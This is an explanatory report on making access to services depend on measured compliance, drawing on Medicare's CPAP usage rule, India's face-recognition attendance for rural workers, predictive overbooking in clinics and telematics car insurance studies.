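# Making access to services depend on machine-measured compliance

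## What does it mean to make access depend on measured compliance?

Eric Umansky, an editor, has sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing at night. He learned that a modem on his breathing machine was sending his nightly hours of use to his medical supplier, which forwarded them to his insurer. According to ProPublica's *You Snooze, You Lose*, he had used the machine too little because he needed a new mask, and the supplier told him that his low use meant the insurer might not pay for the one his doctor had prescribed.

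Conditioned access means that a person gets or keeps a service only if a record shows the required behaviour. The behaviour may be hours on a medical device, gentle braking, attendance at appointments or hours of reported work, and the service may come from an insurer, a clinic or a welfare agency. Such conditions are much older than the software that now checks them. Zajko (2023), in *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance*, argues from Dutch and other cases that most of the problems with automated welfare are old ones, including the standing suspicion of claimants and the secrecy of decisions. Sensors and linked databases mainly change how often an institution can check compliance.

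### From behaviour to appeal

A system that makes access depend on measured compliance has seven linked parts: a behaviour, a sensor or other record of it, a compliance metric, a threshold, a consequence, an exemption and an appeal.

Medicare, the US public insurer for older and disabled people, sets a condition for covering the continuous positive airway pressure (CPAP) machine, the device Umansky uses. The behaviour is sleeping with the mask on, and the record is the machine's log. The compliance metric, the number that stands for the behaviour, is the share of nights with at least four hours of use. The threshold, the value below which the patient loses something, is 70% of nights over 30 consecutive days. According to CGS Medicare's *Positive Airway Pressure (PAP)* (2013), guidance from a Medicare contractor, coverage is conditional for the first three months and continues only if a practitioner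 has seen the patient again, documented an improvement in symptoms and reviewed the data. *Impact of Pressure Variability and Comorbidities on PAP Therapy Compliance and Adherence* reports that Romania's public health insurer sets almost the same figures.

The target outcome is the good that the institution hopes to bring about, which here is better health. Hours of CPAP use are a proxy for it, meaning a stand-in that is easier to measure. The review *Optimizing CPAP Adherence in Obstructive Sleep Apnea* calls the four-hour figure a reimbursement threshold that does not by itself define adequate treatment. Medicare uses the second visit to try to assess the outcome directly, but a patient who feels better and logs three and a half hours a night still fails the usage requirement.

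It is easy to confuse the usage a machine records with the compliance metric calculated from it. CGS Medicare's guidance for suppliers gives the example of a patient whose machine showed 500 hours at the start of November and 650 at the start of December, and does not accept the average of five hours a night as proof of compliance. The same 150 hours could come from 15 nights of ten hours each, which would miss the threshold, and the blower can run when nobody is wearing the mask. Missing data cause a different problem. *From CPAP Prescription to Long-Term Follow-Up* calculated adherence from recorded nights only, because nights with no use could not be distinguished afterwards from nights with no stored data. By that method, a patient with 15 qualifying nights out of 20 recorded scores 75% and passes, but the score falls to 50% if all 30 nights of the month are counted.

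An exemption excuses a person from the condition, and an appeal lets a person contest the result. Medicare allows some leeway at this stage. The usage data can reach the doctor after the follow-up visit, and a patient who misses the usage threshold may try again any number of times, though the supplier cannot bill Medicare until the patient meets it.

India's rural jobs programme has more elaborate protections, at least on paper. A 2005 law known as MGNREGA promised rural households up to 100 days of paid work a year, and a successor law raised that to 125 days in July 2026. *MGNREGA Worker Reductions During the Aadhaar e-KYC Rollout* (2025), by LibTech India, a group of engineers and social scientists who study public services, describes how attendance came to depend on facial recognition. Each worker registers once with a reference photograph linked to Aadhaar, the national identity number.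 A phone app then compares each day's worksite photograph with the reference, and attendance counts only if the two match.

Officials can also delete a worker from the programme's rolls. The ministry's January 2025 rules require them to publish a draft list 30 days ahead, put it before the village assembly, allow 30 days for objections and offer a further appeal within 90 days. The rules do not permit deletion for an incomplete identity check. Yet in the state of Andhra Pradesh, where the rolls shrank by 1.42 million workers (11.4%) in 42 days of the registration drive, LibTech India's field teams found that officials had published no lists and held no hearings. Workers who did not know they faced deletion had little chance to appeal. LibTech India acknowledges that some removals were legitimate, such as those for deaths and duplicate cards.

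The exemption had a similar weakness. In May 2026 the government's press office, PIB, announced that nobody should lose employment merely because an identity check was pending. LibTech India's *Sharp Fall in Worker Rolls During the Transition from MGNREGA* (2026) reports that workers in some places had by then been turned away for that reason. It found no comparable operational detail in the public plans on how officials would identify and restore people left out.

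### Wrongful exclusion and procedural loss

One of two recurring kinds of failure is wrongful exclusion, in which someone loses access even though they met the condition or should have been exempt from it. The Wire's *NMMS Didn't End Corruption in MGNREGA* describes a man who had been in the Indian programme for more than a decade. His registration showed as complete, but the app failed to match his face to the stored image for three consecutive days.

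Procedural loss means losing access because proof was missing or late, regardless of whether the person complied. University of Michigan's *PAP Compliance*, a leaflet for sleep patients, says that anyone whose machine has no modem must bring its data card to the office. If the staff cannot prove use to the insurer, the insurer stops paying after the trial period and the patient must pay to continue.

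Wrongful exclusion and procedural loss can overlap. A patient who wore the mask every night but forgot the card suffers both, while one who left the machine in a cupboard and forgot the card suffers only procedural loss. Procedural losses are easier to count because an agency can find them in its own files. Counting wrongful exclusions means finding out what people really did, which the record failed to establish. In India, for example, LibTech India calculated that the national rolls fell by 6.76 million workers, or 2.5%, in the 15 days around the change of law in July 2026, but it warned that net totals cannot show why any particular worker disappeared.

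### Access or price, reward or withdrawal, record or prediction

A condition on access decides whether a person can have a service at all, while a condition on price changes what they pay for it. A car insurer sets a condition on price when it uses telematics (recording how a vehicle is driven through a plug-in device, a phone or the car itself) to charge hard brakers more. The difference between the two conditions is less clear once a person's means are considered. A CPAP machine costs $400 to $800, according to ProPublica, so a patient whose insurer refuses to cover one can still buy it if they have the money. A patient who can't afford the machine goes without it, just as a driver goes without insurance if the premium is too high.

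Rewarding compliance and withdrawing a benefit for noncompliance can cost people the same amount. An insurer might charge $100 and take off $20 for drivers who prove they drive carefully, or charge $80 and add $20 for drivers it shows to be careless. If the records are perfect, careful drivers pay $80 and careless drivers pay $100 under both schemes. If a driver's record is missing, the driver pays $100 under the first scheme and $80 under the second, so the choice of baseline also determines who bears the cost of a broken sensor. Medicare's rule puts that cost on the patient's side, because payment continues only with proof of compliance. Withdrawals also raise worries about coercion, because they take away something people already rely on.

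The last distinction is between a record of what someone did and a prediction of what they will do. A clinic relies on a record when it discharges patients after three missed appointments, and on a prediction when it refuses a booking because a model predicts the patient won't turn up. In the second case, the patient has no past conduct to correct. A textbook chapter, *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, gives the example of a defendant whom a risk system rated likely to miss court because of how similar people had behaved, although he fully intended to appear.

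*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that decisions of this second sort should be presumed illegitimate when machine learning makes the prediction. Its example is an imagined state that drops its minimum driving age and instead licenses anyone who passes a driving test and whom a statistical model rates unlikely to crash within a year. Accidents are rare, so the developers use speeding violations as a proxy. Neighbourhood and wealth turn out to predict risk, and a teenager who is refused can appeal but gets no explanation to argue against. A rule about past behaviour would usually judge teenagers on things they can change, such as how hard they brake, whereas this model can also count where they live against them. Telematics falls between the two sorts, because the insurer records past driving and uses it to predict future crashes and set a price.

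### Where AI enters

Several of the best-documented systems contain no AI, if AI means a model that learns from data. Medicare's four-hour rule is fixed, and a clerk with a printout could apply it. Wang and colleagues classify Indiana's automated welfare eligibility system as hand-coded rules with no machine learning. Zajko observes that officials and commentators often call fairly simple automation "AI", and describes a Dutch system of the mid-2000s that looked for fraud by comparing a home's water use with the number of people who claimed to live there. Matching records like these requires only a comparison and a cut-off. By contrast, Rotterdam's fraud model, in use from 2017 to 2021, learned from data and computed a risk score for each person from 315 variables.

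*When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes three kinds of automation: putting existing rules into software, training a model to copy human judgments, and learning new rules from data that predict an outcome. A system that makes access depend on compliance can use one or more of these. India's attendance rule is fixed, since a worker was either at the site or not, but officials apply it to a record produced by a face-recognition model. In a telematics policy, the metric itself, the driving score, may be learned. Models that predict missed appointments use a forecast instead of a record. Software can also learn to match records across databases when they are similar but not identical.

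AI can be used even earlier, to write the rules as code. The chapter's warnings about programmers apply to a model that does their job. Programmers make mistakes when they translate policy into code, and where a policy is vague they decide what it means, which amounts to making policy. Code also limits people to the fields its designers foresaw, which can cause errors even without a learned model. In one American system for allocating home care, a form asked about foot problems, and the assessor entered "none" for an amputee who was missing a foot.

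### Why institutions do it

Stopping waste is the reason institutions give most often. ProPublica reports that about a third of CPAP patients do not use the machine as directed, and that Medicare's payments for sleep studies almost quadrupled between 2001 and 2009, to $235 million. A spokeswoman for the insurers' trade association told ProPublica that a cheaper therapy might suit patients who don't use the machine. India's government told Parliament that identity checks reduce leakage and corruption in the jobs programme. But Down To Earth's *Rural ministry backtracks on digital-first attendance system for MGNREGS workers* reports that in July 2025 the ministry ordered staff to check digital attendance by hand after finding "misuse and manipulation" of its app.

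Another argument is scarcity. A speaker quoted in The Hospitalist on CPAP says that an unused device could go to somebody who would benefit more, though the same speaker finds the four-hour rule arbitrary. Car insurers can argue that a discount rewards care and that careful drivers should not pay for reckless ones. The Indian government's case for face checks also appeals to fairness. In October 2026 the rural development minister launched an upgraded attendance app, which Odisha Diary's *Shri Shivraj Singh Chouhan Launches Enhanced NMMS App Version* (2026) describes as security-focused. Jagran's *अब नहीं मारी जाएगी असली मजदूरों की हक की कमाई* (2026) promised in its headline that genuine workers would no longer lose their rightful earnings to fake attendance.

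These are respectable reasons, but the savings that institutions cite for them are hard to interpret. Privacy International's *Stage 2*, a campaign group's critique of benefit surveillance, objects that governments use monitoring to cut the total they pay out and then call the result efficiency. An agency records the same saving whether it removes an idle machine or one that a patient needed. CMS's *Continuous Positive Airway Pressure Devices & Accessories*, from the agency that runs Medicare, attributes 71.2% of improper payments for these devices in the 2024 reporting period to insufficient documentation and 9% to medical necessity. The poorly documented payments could include waste, or they could equally have covered machines that patients use every night.

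### How an accurate system can mostly flag the wrong people

Suppose 100,000 people are subject to a condition and 5,000 of them do not comply. The system correctly flags 90% of those 5,000 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 95,000.

| | Did not comply | Complied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,500 | 4,750 | 9,250 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 90,250 | 90,750 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

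The system is right about 94,750 people, so its vendor could truthfully advertise an accuracy of almost 95%. Yet 51% of the people it flags had complied. This happens because far more people comply than don't, so even a small percentage of those who comply can outnumber a large percentage of those who don't. If *p* is the share who do not comply, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged people who had complied is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *cp*].

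The share of flagged people who had in fact complied depends heavily on *p*, the rate of non-compliance. With 30% non-compliance, close to ProPublica's figure for CPAP, the same system flags 27,000 people correctly and 3,500 wrongly, so only 11.5% of those flagged had complied. At 5% non-compliance, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.5% for nine in ten flags to be correct. Tightening the cut-off to achieve that usually means catching fewer of the people who did not comply. How many fewer depends on the predictor. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, compares two predictors that score equally well on a standard overall measure. When false alarms are held below 10%, one catches up to 80% of true cases and the other only 50%.

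A fixed rule, with no learned model, makes the same 4,750 errors if modems lose the data of 5% of compliant patients. Many conditions apply every month, which adds to the harm. If the errors fell at random, a person who always complied would have a 46% chance of at least one wrong flag in a year. If they fell on the same people each time, as they may when a camera cannot match a particular face, fewer people would be affected, but they would be wrongly flagged repeatedly.

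How many of the 4,750 people wrongly marked as noncompliant lose the service depends on how many appeal and win before the consequence takes effect. If all of them do, the errors take up their time and worry them, but they keep the service. If only one in ten does, 4,275 people lose the service despite having done what the institution asked.

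## Do adherence rules in health care cut off the right patients?

Medicare stops paying for a CPAP machine if the patient fails the usage test in the first 90 days. Whether this cuts off the right patients depends on how much they would have used the machine if they had kept it. Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a large health system, lets patients keep the machine however little they use it, so its records provide some evidence.

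### How the CPAP rule works

The 30 days in which a patient must reach the four-hour, 70% threshold can fall anywhere in the first three months. The last window starts around day 61, so a patient can fall short for two months and still pass. CGS Medicare tells suppliers that the four hours must be continuous, apart from short breaks such as a trip to the toilet. A hospital stay pauses the count of days. If the machine cannot send its data, the supplier may phone the patient and ask them to read the figures off the screen. The follow-up visit must be in person, between day 31 and day 91.

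Patients who narrowly miss the adherence threshold still fail the trial. Medicare then denies claims from the fourth month onwards as not reasonable and necessary, according to Noridian's *Policy Reminder*, guidance from another Medicare contractor. Before trying again, patients need a new clinical evaluation and another sleep test, in a facility rather than at home. Medicare does not pay for masks and other accessories during the second trial. From day 61, a supplier that expects a denial can ask the patient to sign a notice accepting liability for the bill.

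Once a patient has passed, suppliers should still document that the patient uses the machine, but the patient's own statement is enough. Medicare's newer rule for home breathing devices used in chronic lung disease is stricter. In a letter to the agency, the American College of Chest Physicians (CHEST, 2026) accepted a requirement of four hours of use on 70% of days during one 30-day period in the first six months. It objected to also requiring that level in every month for which Medicare pays rent.

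### Where the four hours came from

*Moving toward Equitable Care for Sleep Apnea in the United States* (May, Patel and colleagues, 2023), a policy statement of the American Thoracic Society, traces the threshold of four hours' use on 70% of days to a 1993 study of 35 patients. The researchers wanted to separate regular users from irregular ones and agreed on the threshold among themselves. They chose four hours based on what was then known about the need for sleep, and 70% of days because that is about five days in seven, which left the weekend free. Only 16 of the 35 patients qualified as regular users.

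Medicare adopted the threshold in 2008, and most commercial insurers followed. May and colleagues searched the literature and interviewed specialists who had worked in the field at the time, and found no clinical justification for it. The Department of Veterans Affairs does not use the rule, reasoning that even a few hours may help.

Some later evidence for four hours comes from a study of a different question. Weaver, Maislin and colleagues (2007), in *Relationship Between Hours of CPAP Use and Achieving Normal Levels of Sleepiness*, followed patients with severe apnoea for three months and looked for the point beyond which more use brought smaller gains. That point was four hours for sleepiness as rated by patients, six hours for sleepiness measured in a laboratory, and seven and a half hours for daily functioning. A patient on three hours a night has not reached the point where gains taper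 off, and that point is little guide to the smallest amount of use that helps.

Subgroup results in *Predictors of the Efficacy for Daytime Sleepiness*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, suggest that three hours of treatment a night can relieve sleepiness in mild apnoea, while moderate cases need about four hours and severe cases about five. A single threshold would therefore be too strict for some patients and too lax for others.

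### Do patients below the threshold benefit?

In *Dose-response relationship between positive airway pressure therapy and excessive daytime sleepiness*, Pascoe, Bena and colleagues (2022) analysed data from the HomePAP trial, which gave all its sleep apnoea patients a CPAP machine. They looked at 119 patients who had been unusually sleepy at the start. Over three months, 54 of them (45%) used the machine for four hours on at least 70% of nights. By the end, 95 of the 119 had a normal sleepiness score, though about half of those 95 had not met that threshold for use.

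The paper's figures can also be used to calculate the share of patients on each side of the threshold who reached normal sleepiness, which matters more for a rule that takes machines away. Roughly 47 of the 65 patients below the threshold (72%) had reached it, compared with about 48 of the 54 above (89%). Patients who passed did better, but most of those who failed had also recovered by this measure. Medicare would have passed a few of the patients who failed, because it accepts the best 30 days, while the trial counted all three months.

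Pascoe and colleagues nevertheless support the current criteria. Patients who averaged four hours or more had nearly three times the odds of reaching normal sleepiness, and the four-hour, 70% cut-off struck the best balance between identifying patients who recovered and excluding those who did not. These findings give doctors good reason to encourage longer use, but they are a weaker reason to remove a machine, because a patient who was using it for three hours a night would then be unable to use it at all.

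The HomePAP data cannot show how many of the 47 recovered because of the machine, since every patient had one and some might have felt less sleepy without it. Comparing CPAP with a sham machine, which delivers too little pressure to work, provides better evidence. May and colleagues cite research by Gaisl and colleagues which found that, among patients who missed Medicare's threshold, real CPAP reduced sleepiness and improved blood pressure compared with the sham.

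### What happened to patients the rule would have dropped

In May 2026 Dennis Hwang, a sleep physician at Kaiser, presented an analysis of 132,492 adults who had received CPAP machines there. HealthDay's *Early Nonadherence to CPAP Does Not Predict Treatment Abandonment* (2026) gives the fullest figures. Hwang's team checked whether each patient would have passed Medicare's test at 90 days, then measured use in the twelfth month. Overall, 49% would have passed, compared with 53.5% of those aged 65 or older. Of those who would have failed, 36% were still using the machine a year after they received it.

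That 36% includes people who barely used CPAP. Among all the patients who would have failed, 20.9% averaged at least two hours a night in month 12 and 13.6% averaged at least four. The second figure is part of the first. The Hospitalist's *CMS CPAP Rule Could Deny Coverage for Some Who Benefit Long Term* (2026) reports that 67,867 patients would have failed, which gives this approximate breakdown.

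| Use in month 12 | Share of those who would have failed | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 43,400 |
| Some, but under 2 hours a night | 15% | 10,200 |
| 2 to 4 hours | 7% | 5,000 |
| 4 hours or more | 14% | 9,200 |

About 9,200 people failed a test that would have ended their coverage but went on to average the four hours that Medicare requires. Another 5,000 averaged between two and four hours, which may be beneficial according to American Thoracic Society guidelines. The logs are accurate and these patients did miss the threshold, so cutting them off would not be a wrongful exclusion, and an appeal about the facts would not help them. The problem is where the threshold is set and when Medicare applies it.

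The same table also partly supports the rule, since nearly two thirds of the machines it would have withdrawn were idle a year later. The American Thoracic Society's press release, *Early CPAP Struggles Don't Predict Treatment Failure, Study Finds* (2026), overstates these results. It describes patients who missed the four-hour threshold as still using the machine for at least two hours a night, but only about one in five did. The published accounts also don't give the share of passing patients who were still using the machine at month 12, so nobody can tell how well the 90-day test predicts who will persist.

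The data have three other limitations. Hwang's team excluded patients with no recorded use, who would all have failed and whose machines were probably idle, so the true share of idle machines is probably higher. HealthDay gives the study period as 2020 to 2023, but The Hospitalist gives it as 2015 to 2023. Finally, Kaiser's patients faced no deadline. Some of those who fell short might have worn the mask more if they had risked losing it, and would then have kept it under the rule.

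A lower threshold could recover many idle machines while letting more of the patients who persist keep theirs. In *Patterns and stability of long-term adherence in continuous positive airway pressure therapy*, a cohort study, only 6% of patients who were not using CPAP at one year later reached high use, compared with 29% of those with low use. May and colleagues would prefer to judge treatment by whether the patient feels better. For insurers that insist on a number, they propose an average of two hours a night over 30 days, reached by the end of a six-month trial. They would also let patients who don't want to continue return the machine early.

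### Who fails the test

Younger patients, women, non-White patients, poorer patients and those with milder apnoea were more likely to fail in Hwang's data. Some of the differences were modest. Patients who failed had an average age of 53.7 and 62.6% were men, while those who passed had an average age of 56.4 and 68.5% were men.

The income gap is larger in other studies. At a 2021 conference, Sairam Parthasarathy, a sleep researcher at the University of Arizona, presented data showing that CPAP use rose in every income group until day 90, after which the groups diverged sharply. After a year, adherence in the richest quarter was more than twice that in the poorest. Parthasarathy blamed Medicare's rule, though The Hospitalist's *Report from the CHEST Health Policy and Advocacy Committee (HPAC) Conference* (2021) notes that the link is observational.

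The rule cannot fully explain the gap, because the gap also appears where nobody loses a machine. May and colleagues cite a study of veterans whose benefits covered all the costs of treatment. In the poorest neighbourhoods, 34% of patients used CPAP for four hours or more, against 62% in the richest. In the HomePAP trial, which also covered all costs, Black participants averaged 92 minutes a day less than White participants. Most likely, poorer patients use the machine less to begin with, and more of them then lose it under the rule.

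Many of the suggested causes have little to do with motivation. May and colleagues list shift work, noise, crowded housing, unreliable electricity and the cost of trying another mask. Short sleep also makes the four-hour threshold harder to reach, because a person who sleeps five hours must wear the mask for 80% of the night, while a person who sleeps eight needs to wear it for only half. Pascoe and colleagues found that use measured as a share of sleep, which may seem fairer, predicted recovery no better than plain hours did, perhaps because they had to rely on patients' own estimates of how long they slept.

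The rule also gives suppliers a reason to call patients who are struggling and fix problems with their masks, because suppliers get paid beyond the third month only for patients who pass. But it gives them an even stronger reason to concentrate on patients who need one call and neglect those who need ten. May and colleagues acknowledge both effects and worry more about the second.

### The case for a deadline

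An insurer cannot see how much a patient wants the treatment. May and colleagues oppose the present rule, but they explain its logic with signalling theory, the economic study of how people credibly show what others cannot observe. A useful signal is easy for people who intend to use the machine and too much trouble for people who don't. Using it for four hours a night is a reasonably good signal for somebody with a quiet bedroom and a regular schedule, but a night-shift worker may want the treatment just as much and be unable to manage four hours.

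CGS Medicare defends the 90-day limit by arguing that most problems with mask fit or dry air show up in the first few days, so the patient still has time to meet the requirement even if the supplier takes four to six weeks to fix them. Oren Cohen, a sleep physician at Mount Sinai in New York, told The Hospitalist that getting a patient back into the clinic and adjusting masks and pressures can take longer than the rule allows. The HomePAP figures fit Cohen's account a little better, since the share of patients meeting the threshold rose from 38% at one month to 45% at three.

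Saving money is a reasonable aim, but Medicare pursues it unevenly. According to May and colleagues, Medicare sets no usage test for power wheelchairs, hospital beds or portable oxygen, all of which cost more than a CPAP machine. They also reviewed coverage in Australia, England and Canada and found no adherence requirement in any of them.

The deadline might also help by making people use the machine more. Cistulli, Armitstead and colleagues (2019), in *Short-term CPAP adherence in obstructive sleep apnea*, found that 75% of new users in a large database met Medicare's definition, with average use of 5.1 hours a night. At Kaiser, which has no cut-off, the figure was 49%. This comparison alone doesn't show that the deadline caused the difference of 26 percentage points.

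But the two groups may differ in much besides the rule, including how ill the patients were, how much help they had, which machines they used and how the researchers counted missing nights. In 2019 Sanjay Patel reported from national US data that adherence varied with age, sex and the date of set-up. The Hospitalist reported at the time that the effects of patients, providers and selection had yet to be separated. May and colleagues cite another large American sample, in which adherence was 40% in the poorest postcodes and 47% in the richest. Those rates are about as far below Cistulli's figure as Kaiser's is, so differences in selection and counting could plausibly account for the whole gap.

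Comparing the present with the past is also hard, because masks, machines and remote monitoring have all changed since Medicare adopted the threshold in 2008. *Adherence to continuous positive airway pressure therapy*, a review from that year, reported that 46% to 83% of patients fell short of four hours a night. A fair test would randomly assign similar patients to coverage with or without the deadline. May and colleagues call for trials of different coverage policies in the general population.

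### Using the same data to help

Coaches can also use the nightly log that insurers use to decide when to stop paying, to choose which patients to call. *Impact of an Extended Telemonitoring and Coaching Program* (2022) compared 26,489 patients of nine equipment suppliers. Of these, 3,264 had twelve months of remote monitoring and coaching through a commercial programme, 15,424 had three months, and 7,801 had none.

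| Average hours a night | Month 3 | Month 12 | Month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coaching | 4.3 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 12 months of coaching | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.3 |

Patients with three months of coaching also averaged 4.6 hours in month 3, but by month 12 they averaged the same as patients who had had no coaching. Patients coached for longer kept an advantage of about 24 minutes a night while the coaching lasted, but six months after it stopped the advantage had shrunk to six minutes. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and supplier but did not assign patients at random, so the coached patients may have differed in other ways.

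The gains are small, and coaching also costs money. Still, the uncoached group's figures show a weakness in Medicare's timing. Medicare looks closely only at the first three months, but average use fell by more than an hour between month 3 and month 18. A patient can pass in month 3, stop using the machine in month 6 and remain covered, while someone who is slowly getting used to the mask has already lost coverage.

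### Weight-loss drugs and coaching apps

Some US employers and insurers pay for weight-loss drugs only if the member takes part in a coaching programme, often through an app. The programme might measure compliance by counting weigh-ins, finished lessons or messages to a coach. A fixed rule is enough to check these counts, even if the app uses a learned model to write its advice.

App use measures adherence less directly than CPAP hours do, because wearing the mask is the treatment, whereas opening an app is at most an aid to it. A member who takes every injection and loses weight could still lose coverage for ignoring the app, while a member who taps through the lessons each week could keep coverage without taking the drug. The insurer's pharmacy records would show more directly whether a member is collecting the drug, and checking them would require nothing from the patient.

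A coach can help people taking these drugs with diet and side effects, and may notice when somebody is doing badly. The drugs are also expensive, and an insurer may want evidence that a member is committed before it pays for years of treatment. But, as with withdrawn CPAP machines, lower spending alone cannot show that requiring members to use a coaching app works. That would take evidence like Kaiser's, on the weight and health of members who ignore the app but keep the drug.

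### Overbooking patients who may not turn up

Clinics lose time when patients miss appointments. A clinic can train a model on past bookings to estimate each patient's chance of missing their next appointment, then book two high-risk patients into the same slot. This system uses a learned prediction rather than a fixed rule.

Suppose the model gives each of two patients a 40% chance of not coming, and is right on average. Booking both patients into the same slot, rather than only one, cuts the chance that the slot stands empty from 40% to 16%, which helps the clinic and anyone on its waiting list. But 36% of the time both turn up and one has to wait. A patient who comes has a 30% chance of having to wait for the other, which makes the average wait six minutes if appointments last 20 minutes. Patients whom the model rates as reliable get a slot to themselves, so they don't face this wait.

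The longer waits therefore fall on people who kept their appointments but whom the model grouped with people who don't. If Black patients at a clinic miss more appointments because they have longer journeys or less control over their working hours, the model will put more of them in double-booked slots. Removing race from the data would not fix this, since distance, insurance type and past attendance carry much of the same information. The clinic would have to compare waiting times between groups, and it could then spread the double-booked slots more evenly, though this would leave some idle time.

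The clinic could also use the prediction to help patients attend. Offering those at high risk a reminder call, a lift or an evening appointment would fill some of the same slots, and a wrong prediction would waste a phone call without making the patient wait.

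## Does monitored driving make car insurance safer and fairer?

Car insurers that offer monitored policies predict behaviour, as a clinic's overbooking model does. The clinic's model can lengthen the waits of patients who never learn that it exists, but insured drivers usually know that they are monitored and can respond. Monitoring might therefore make them drive more safely. It might also make prices fairer by matching them more closely to each driver's risk. An insurer could achieve either effect without the other.

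### How a driving score becomes a price

Nine of the ten largest US insurers offer a telematics programme, according to Consumers' Checkbook, a consumer guide. The factors they list include hard braking, quick acceleration, speeding, fast cornering, phone use, mileage and time of day. Many insurers don't explain what counts as hard braking or how much each factor matters. GEICO, which is clearer than most about phones, counts handheld calls and active phone use above 6 mph, and warns that its app cannot distinguish between a driver and a passenger holding the phone.

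Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2019), in *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking*, studied an insurer that scored each day's driving. The online appendix to *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking* estimates from about five million days of driving how the score depended on two behaviours:

daily score ≈ 82.1 − 0.18 × miles driven − 3.79 × hard brakes

One hard brake therefore lowers the score by about as much as 21 miles of driving. Mileage and hard braking together explain about 57% of the variation in daily scores. The equation is the researchers' approximation, and it does not show whether the insurer used fixed weights or a learned model.

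The insurer then used the score to set a discount. Each extra ten points on a driver's average score was associated with a further 1.9% off the premium. By these estimates, a driver who braked hard one fewer time each day would save about 0.7%.

*Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) analysed a monitoring programme that could raise prices as well as lower them. New customers who agreed to monitoring received a sign-up discount averaging 4.6% and used a plug-in device for up to six months. The device could beep when it recorded behaviour that would count against them. At renewal, monitored drivers got a further 7% off on average, which continued in later periods, but some paid a surcharge. Customers could leave without penalty during a two-month grace period, after seeing a projection of their discount. Anyone who left later received the maximum surcharge.

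A driver can also lose their policy because of a poor score. New York's guidelines prevent insurers from using the data to raise a premium or refuse a renewal, according to Consumers' Checkbook, but most state regulators have not written rules for these programmes.

### Do monitored drivers crash less?

Jin and Vasserman had data on more than one million customers of a large US insurer in 22 states, from 2012 to 2016. Customers who completed monitoring made fewer claims than those who did not, perhaps because safer drivers volunteered, or because the volunteers drove more carefully while the device was in the car.

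The researchers could separate the two explanations because monitoring took place only in a customer's first six-month policy period. If the volunteers were simply safer drivers, their claims should have stayed just as low after the device came out. If monitoring made them more careful, their claims should have risen. The researchers compared the change in the volunteers' claims with the change among unmonitored customers over the same periods, a method known as difference-in-differences:

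claims = α + τ × monitored + ω × after + θ × (monitored × after) + controls

"Monitored" is 1 for a customer who completed monitoring and 0 for anyone else, and "after" is 1 for the periods after monitoring ended. The term ω measures changes that affected everyone, and τ is the gap between the two groups during the monitored period. The coefficient of interest is θ, which measures how much more claims rose among monitored customers than among others once monitoring stopped.

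That rise was 0.009 claims per driver, so 1,000 volunteers made about nine fewer claims in the monitored period than in a later one, or 23% fewer. The device collected data for only 142 days on average, and adjusting for a full six months raises the reduction to 30%, the paper's headline figure.

In the first period, drivers who volunteered for monitoring made about 14 fewer claims per 1,000 drivers than comparable unmonitored customers. More careful driving explains nine of the 14, or 64%, and the other five arose because safer drivers were more likely to volunteer. The reduction from more careful driving did not last beyond the monitoring, but a smaller gap persisted because of who had volunteered.

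The insurer had no record of customers' claims before they joined, so Jin and Vasserman compared driving during monitoring with driving afterwards. If monitoring had taught people lasting habits, this comparison would understate the benefit of monitoring. They looked for such learning using customers' earlier speeding violations and found no clear sign of it.

The 30% figure also applies only to people who chose monitoring and completed it, typically 10% to 20% of customers. Those who refuse may be less able to change how they drive, and Jin and Vasserman expect a smaller average effect across all drivers. A regulator therefore could not assume that compulsory monitoring would cut claims by 30%.

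Soleymanian and colleagues found that over 26 weeks, monitored customers cut their daily hard brakes by an average of 21% but did not drive fewer miles. This is unsurprising, since most people find it easier to brake gently than to shorten their commute. The researchers had no braking data from before monitoring began or from unmonitored cars, so they could not rule out other causes as firmly as Jin and Vasserman could. For example, new drivers might have improved with practice anyway, although experienced drivers improved too.

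About 15% of participants removed the device in weeks 11 and 12 of the 26-week monitoring period, just after learning their updated discount, which they could keep. An insurer that wants safer driving all year may have to monitor all year, and neither study tested whether drivers would keep responding for that long.

### Do drivers share the gains?

The score helped the insurer identify safer drivers. After monitoring, the best-scoring fifth of drivers had 60% fewer claims than unmonitored customers, and the worst-scoring fifth had 40% more. The insurer could not see these differences from age, location and accident history alone, so the score let it charge people closer to what they cost to insure.

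Jin and Vasserman estimate that the programme was worth $13.30 per driver per year across the market, counting gains to consumers and the insurer and losses to its competitors. Safer driving accounted for 64% of that. The insurer did not raise its basic prices for customers who refused monitoring.

The fairness of the resulting prices depends partly on what the driving score replaces. Most US states let insurers consider credit scores, job titles and education. Michael DeLong of the Consumer Federation of America told Consumers' Checkbook that driving data could help if it moved insurers away from factors unconnected to accident risk. The insurer in the programme that Jin and Vasserman studied applied the driving discount on top of its usual pricing, which included financial records, so a careful driver with poor credit got a discount on a premium that the credit record had already raised.

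The insurer also kept the driving scores from its competitors. If a driver turns out to be 30% safer than expected, the insurer can offer a discount much smaller than 30% and still expect the driver to stay, because other insurers don't know how safe the driver is. Forcing the insurer to share the scores should let competitors make such drivers better offers.

Jin and Vasserman's model predicts a drawback. They estimate that the average customer would need to expect a gain of $93 to accept monitoring, because of lost privacy, inconvenience or the effort of driving carefully. The insurer must therefore offer a discount at the start and recover the cost from its advantage at renewal. If competitors can see the scores, that advantage shrinks, the insurer offers smaller sign-up discounts and fewer people choose monitoring. The model compares the actual programme with two hypothetical ones:

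| | Actual programme | Most profitable pricing | Forced sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up discount | 4.6% | 22.1% | 8.3% |
| Monitored share of the market | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Insurer's annual profit per driver | $46.50 | $61.20 | $49.30 |
| Annual consumer gain per driver over the actual programme | – | $4.70 | $2.20 |

The paper's conclusion that forced sharing lowers consumer welfare comes from comparing the last two columns. Consumers gain $2.20 under forced sharing and $4.70 if the insurer keeps the data and sets its most profitable prices. But the insurer was not charging those prices. Forced sharing leaves consumers slightly better off than the programme the insurer actually ran.

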